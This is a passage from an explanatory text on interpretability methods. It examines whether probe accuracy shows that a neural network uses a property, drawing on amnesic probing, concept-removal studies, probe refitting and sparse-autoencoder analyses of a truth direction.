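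A high probe score therefore doesn't show that the training task required the property. But these experiments don't show that a network trained on ordinary pairs ignores tense, because tense might help with those pairs. Testing whether the network uses tense requires changing its activations.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked how much BERT needs a property such as part of speech to predict a word. Their method removes the property and measures the effect on the predictions:

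1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Subtract each activation's component along the probe's directions. A probe for a property with two values has one direction, while a probe for dozens of parts of speech has dozens.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats guessing.
4. Let the network continue from the edited activations, and compare its predictions with the originals.
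5. Do the same after removing equally many random directions, because deleting much of an activation does damage whatever it contains.

Elazar and colleagues found that probe accuracy for a property was not correlated with the property's importance for BERT's predictions. A researcher therefore could not identify the properties BERT relies on most by ranking them by probe accuracy.

The random directions in the last step control only for general damage. They don't show whether the removed directions also encoded other information that correlates with the property.

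### Removing too much

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar et al., 2022) reports that even in a set-up designed to favour the concept's own features, the probe gave some weight to others. Removing the features such a probe uses can leave part of the concept behind, and in the worst case it destroys all the features the task needs.

The earlier example of truth and familiar wording, with the activation h = (t, 3c) + noise, shows how this can mislead. Removing its difference-of-means direction, (2, 5.4), gives

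h₁′ = 0.88h₁ − 0.33h₂ and h₂′ = 0.12h₂ − 0.33h₁.

Two networks could have this activation but judge truth differently. One uses the sign of the first coordinate, and the other uses the sign of the second, so it relies only on the confounder. The removal lowers the first network's accuracy from 84% to 48% and the second's from 95% to 52%. Both end up close to chance, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show which network used truth.

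### Removing too little

Many studies remove a probe's direction only once. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why it is then hard to interpret a network's output not getting worse. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe reads only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). If the network uses the second copy, its output doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use y. If it uses the first copy, its output collapses even though y is still available in the second copy.

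One can check the removal by fitting a new probe afterward. Jiang did this for small networks that tracked whether a string had contained an odd number of ones so far, the result of successive permutations, or the depth of nested brackets. On brackets, a transformer's probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the removal and after refitting. On odd and even counts, accuracy was 0.987 before and 0.988 after for Mamba, a type of network that updates a running state instead of using attention. The new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

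Removing directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, gave very different results. The next table shows how much of its accuracy above chance the network lost. Each layer has 128 dimensions.

| Task | Network | Directions removed, on average | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | Transformer | 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Odd or even | Mamba | 72 | 46% | 0% |
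| Permutations | Transformer | 96 | 97% | 4% |
| Brackets | Transformer | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Brackets | Transformer | 100 | 93% | 59% |

Removing a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9% on the first two tasks. That small drop was clearly misleading, because these networks have to output the property that the probe decodes. When the property and the output differ, a large drop is harder to interpret, because removing most of a layer's directions is likely to delete related information too, and the random control doesn't detect this.

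Even the repeated removal was often incomplete, since many runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe's accuracy fell to chance. In one Mamba run, by contrast, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy at telling odd counts from even ones to 51.4%, but the network did the task as well as before. The information may have survived in a form that a linear probe can't read, such as the length of the activation vector.

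For a property with two values, subtracting the component along the difference-of-means direction removes every linear copy at once. The two groups then have equal averages, so logistic regression can no longer predict the property from the activations. But removing that direction also ruined both networks in the example with truth and familiar wording. Removing a property this thoroughly can easily remove its confounders too.

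The layer where a probe works best may also be a poor place to intervene. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M on the bracket task and found the highest probe accuracy, 98.8%, at the last of its 12 layers. Removing the probe's direction lowered task accuracy most when done four layers earlier, by an average of 30 points. The size of the drop varied widely between runs. Because Jiang removed only one direction at a time, the drop measures how fragile each layer is and doesn't show where the network needs the information.

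### Decoded puzzle states

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by refining a high-level and a low-level internal state over 16 steps. At the last step, probes on the high-level state detected digits repeated within a row with 88% accuracy, incorrect digits with 82.5% and valid maze paths with 95.7%. But removing the probes' directions changed the network's answers about as little as removing random ones. Setting the whole high-level state to zero at every step, by contrast, lowered Sudoku accuracy by 19.3 percentage points.

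They conclude that the probe directions have no special causal role. Jiang's results suggest another explanation, that the information survived elsewhere in the 512-dimensional state. Refitting the probe would help tell the two explanations apart.

Some of the probe scores are also less impressive than they look. The network fills 82% of Sudoku cells correctly and finds a valid path in 92% of mazes, so a probe that always answered "correct" or "valid" would score nearly as well unless the test data were balanced. If a probe barely decodes a property, the effect of removing the probe's direction is weak evidence of whether the network uses that property.

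Patching gave clearer evidence that probe accuracy and influence can differ. Probes could decode from either state whether a maze path was valid, with 95.7% accuracy for the high-level state and 92.1% for the low-level one. But replacing the low-level state with one from another maze, at any single step from the fourth on, lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when it lowered the share by 26 points.

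### Wrong answers with the right value inside

Sometimes a model's mistakes are evidence that it has not used what a probe decodes. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that assigned one word to KEY1 and, after 256 tokens of filler, another word to KEY2. After more filler, the prompt asked for KEY1. The model answered correctly only 20% of the time. When it chose a wrong word from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right word with 73.9% accuracy.

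Chance is about 2%, which is a weak baseline because a probe that could identify the two words assigned in the prompt, but not which key each belonged to, would be right half the time. The result was also the best of four, as accuracy fell to 0.390 with 512 tokens of filler, and to 0.354 and 0.124 on a harder task in which the prompt gave the same key several values and the correct answer was the first.

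The model failed to turn the available information into a correct answer, but the information may still have made the right word more likely without making it the most likely. Researchers could test this by removing the information from the activations and checking whether the right word becomes less likely.

The failure may also happen very late in the network. The probe's accuracy was 0.083 at layer 18 and 0.739 at the last layer, where little computation remains. In patching experiments, late attention modules tended to restore the right answer and late MLPs to corrupt it. The model could do the task when the information was closer. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised its score from 0 to 399 out of 400.

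### Splitting up a truth probe

A probe's direction can affect a model's output even if many of the features it weights most heavily do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined Bürger and colleagues' truth direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to judge factual statements falsely. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing it changed 18.1% of the model's True/False answers.

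They then split the activations into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder. If fᵢ is a feature's activity and dᵢ its direction, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ).

They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and separately by how much small changes in each affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The table shows the effect of removing different sets of 16 features.

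| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues report that removing 54 features high on both rankings changed 27% of answers. Removing the features best aligned with the probe shifted the probe's score three times as much but changed half as many answers.

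The features in the top row contributed most to the probe's score on real inputs, and removing them also changed the most answers, so the separation between decoding and influence looks less fundamental. The mismatch arises mainly when researchers rank features by the probe's weights alone, because a feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active.

It is also unclear whether the changed answers show that the model uses information about truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to losing evidence for "True", but removing a feature that promoted the answer "True" regardless of the statement would have the same effect. Replacing each feature's activity with its average, instead of zero, would preserve such a constant effect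 while removing information about individual statements.

### What each outcome permits

When a property is decodable and removing its direction changes the output, the network depends on something in that direction. Attributing the effect to the property itself requires a more specific prediction about the output. Swapping one value of the property for another is a better test than deletion because the new value often implies a particular new output, as it did when individual discs were edited in Othello. The swap should also work on inputs where the property and its likely confounders disagree. The truth interventions on affirmative Spanish translations did not meet this condition because truth and probable text nearly coincided in those inputs.

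When a property is decodable but removing it doesn't change the network's output, researchers should first check that a new probe, ideally a nonlinear one as well, can no longer decode it. They should also check whether later layers can recover it from unedited positions. If the property is gone and can't be recovered, and the output still doesn't change, the network doesn't need it at that point for that task. The network may still use it in an earlier layer or on other inputs.

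A direction that decodes the property poorly can also have a large effect. The simplest case is a component that has the same value for every input and always promotes "True". A probe can't use it to tell statements apart, but removing it could change many answers. The network may also use a related variable that the labels describe badly, as happened with black and white discs in Othello. The intervention can also create the effect. Jiang cites Makelov and colleagues (2024), where changing activations influenced the output through a normally dormant pathway. To distinguish these cases, researchers can try other labels for the direction and check whether its natural variation between inputs predicts the same output changes that the intervention produces.
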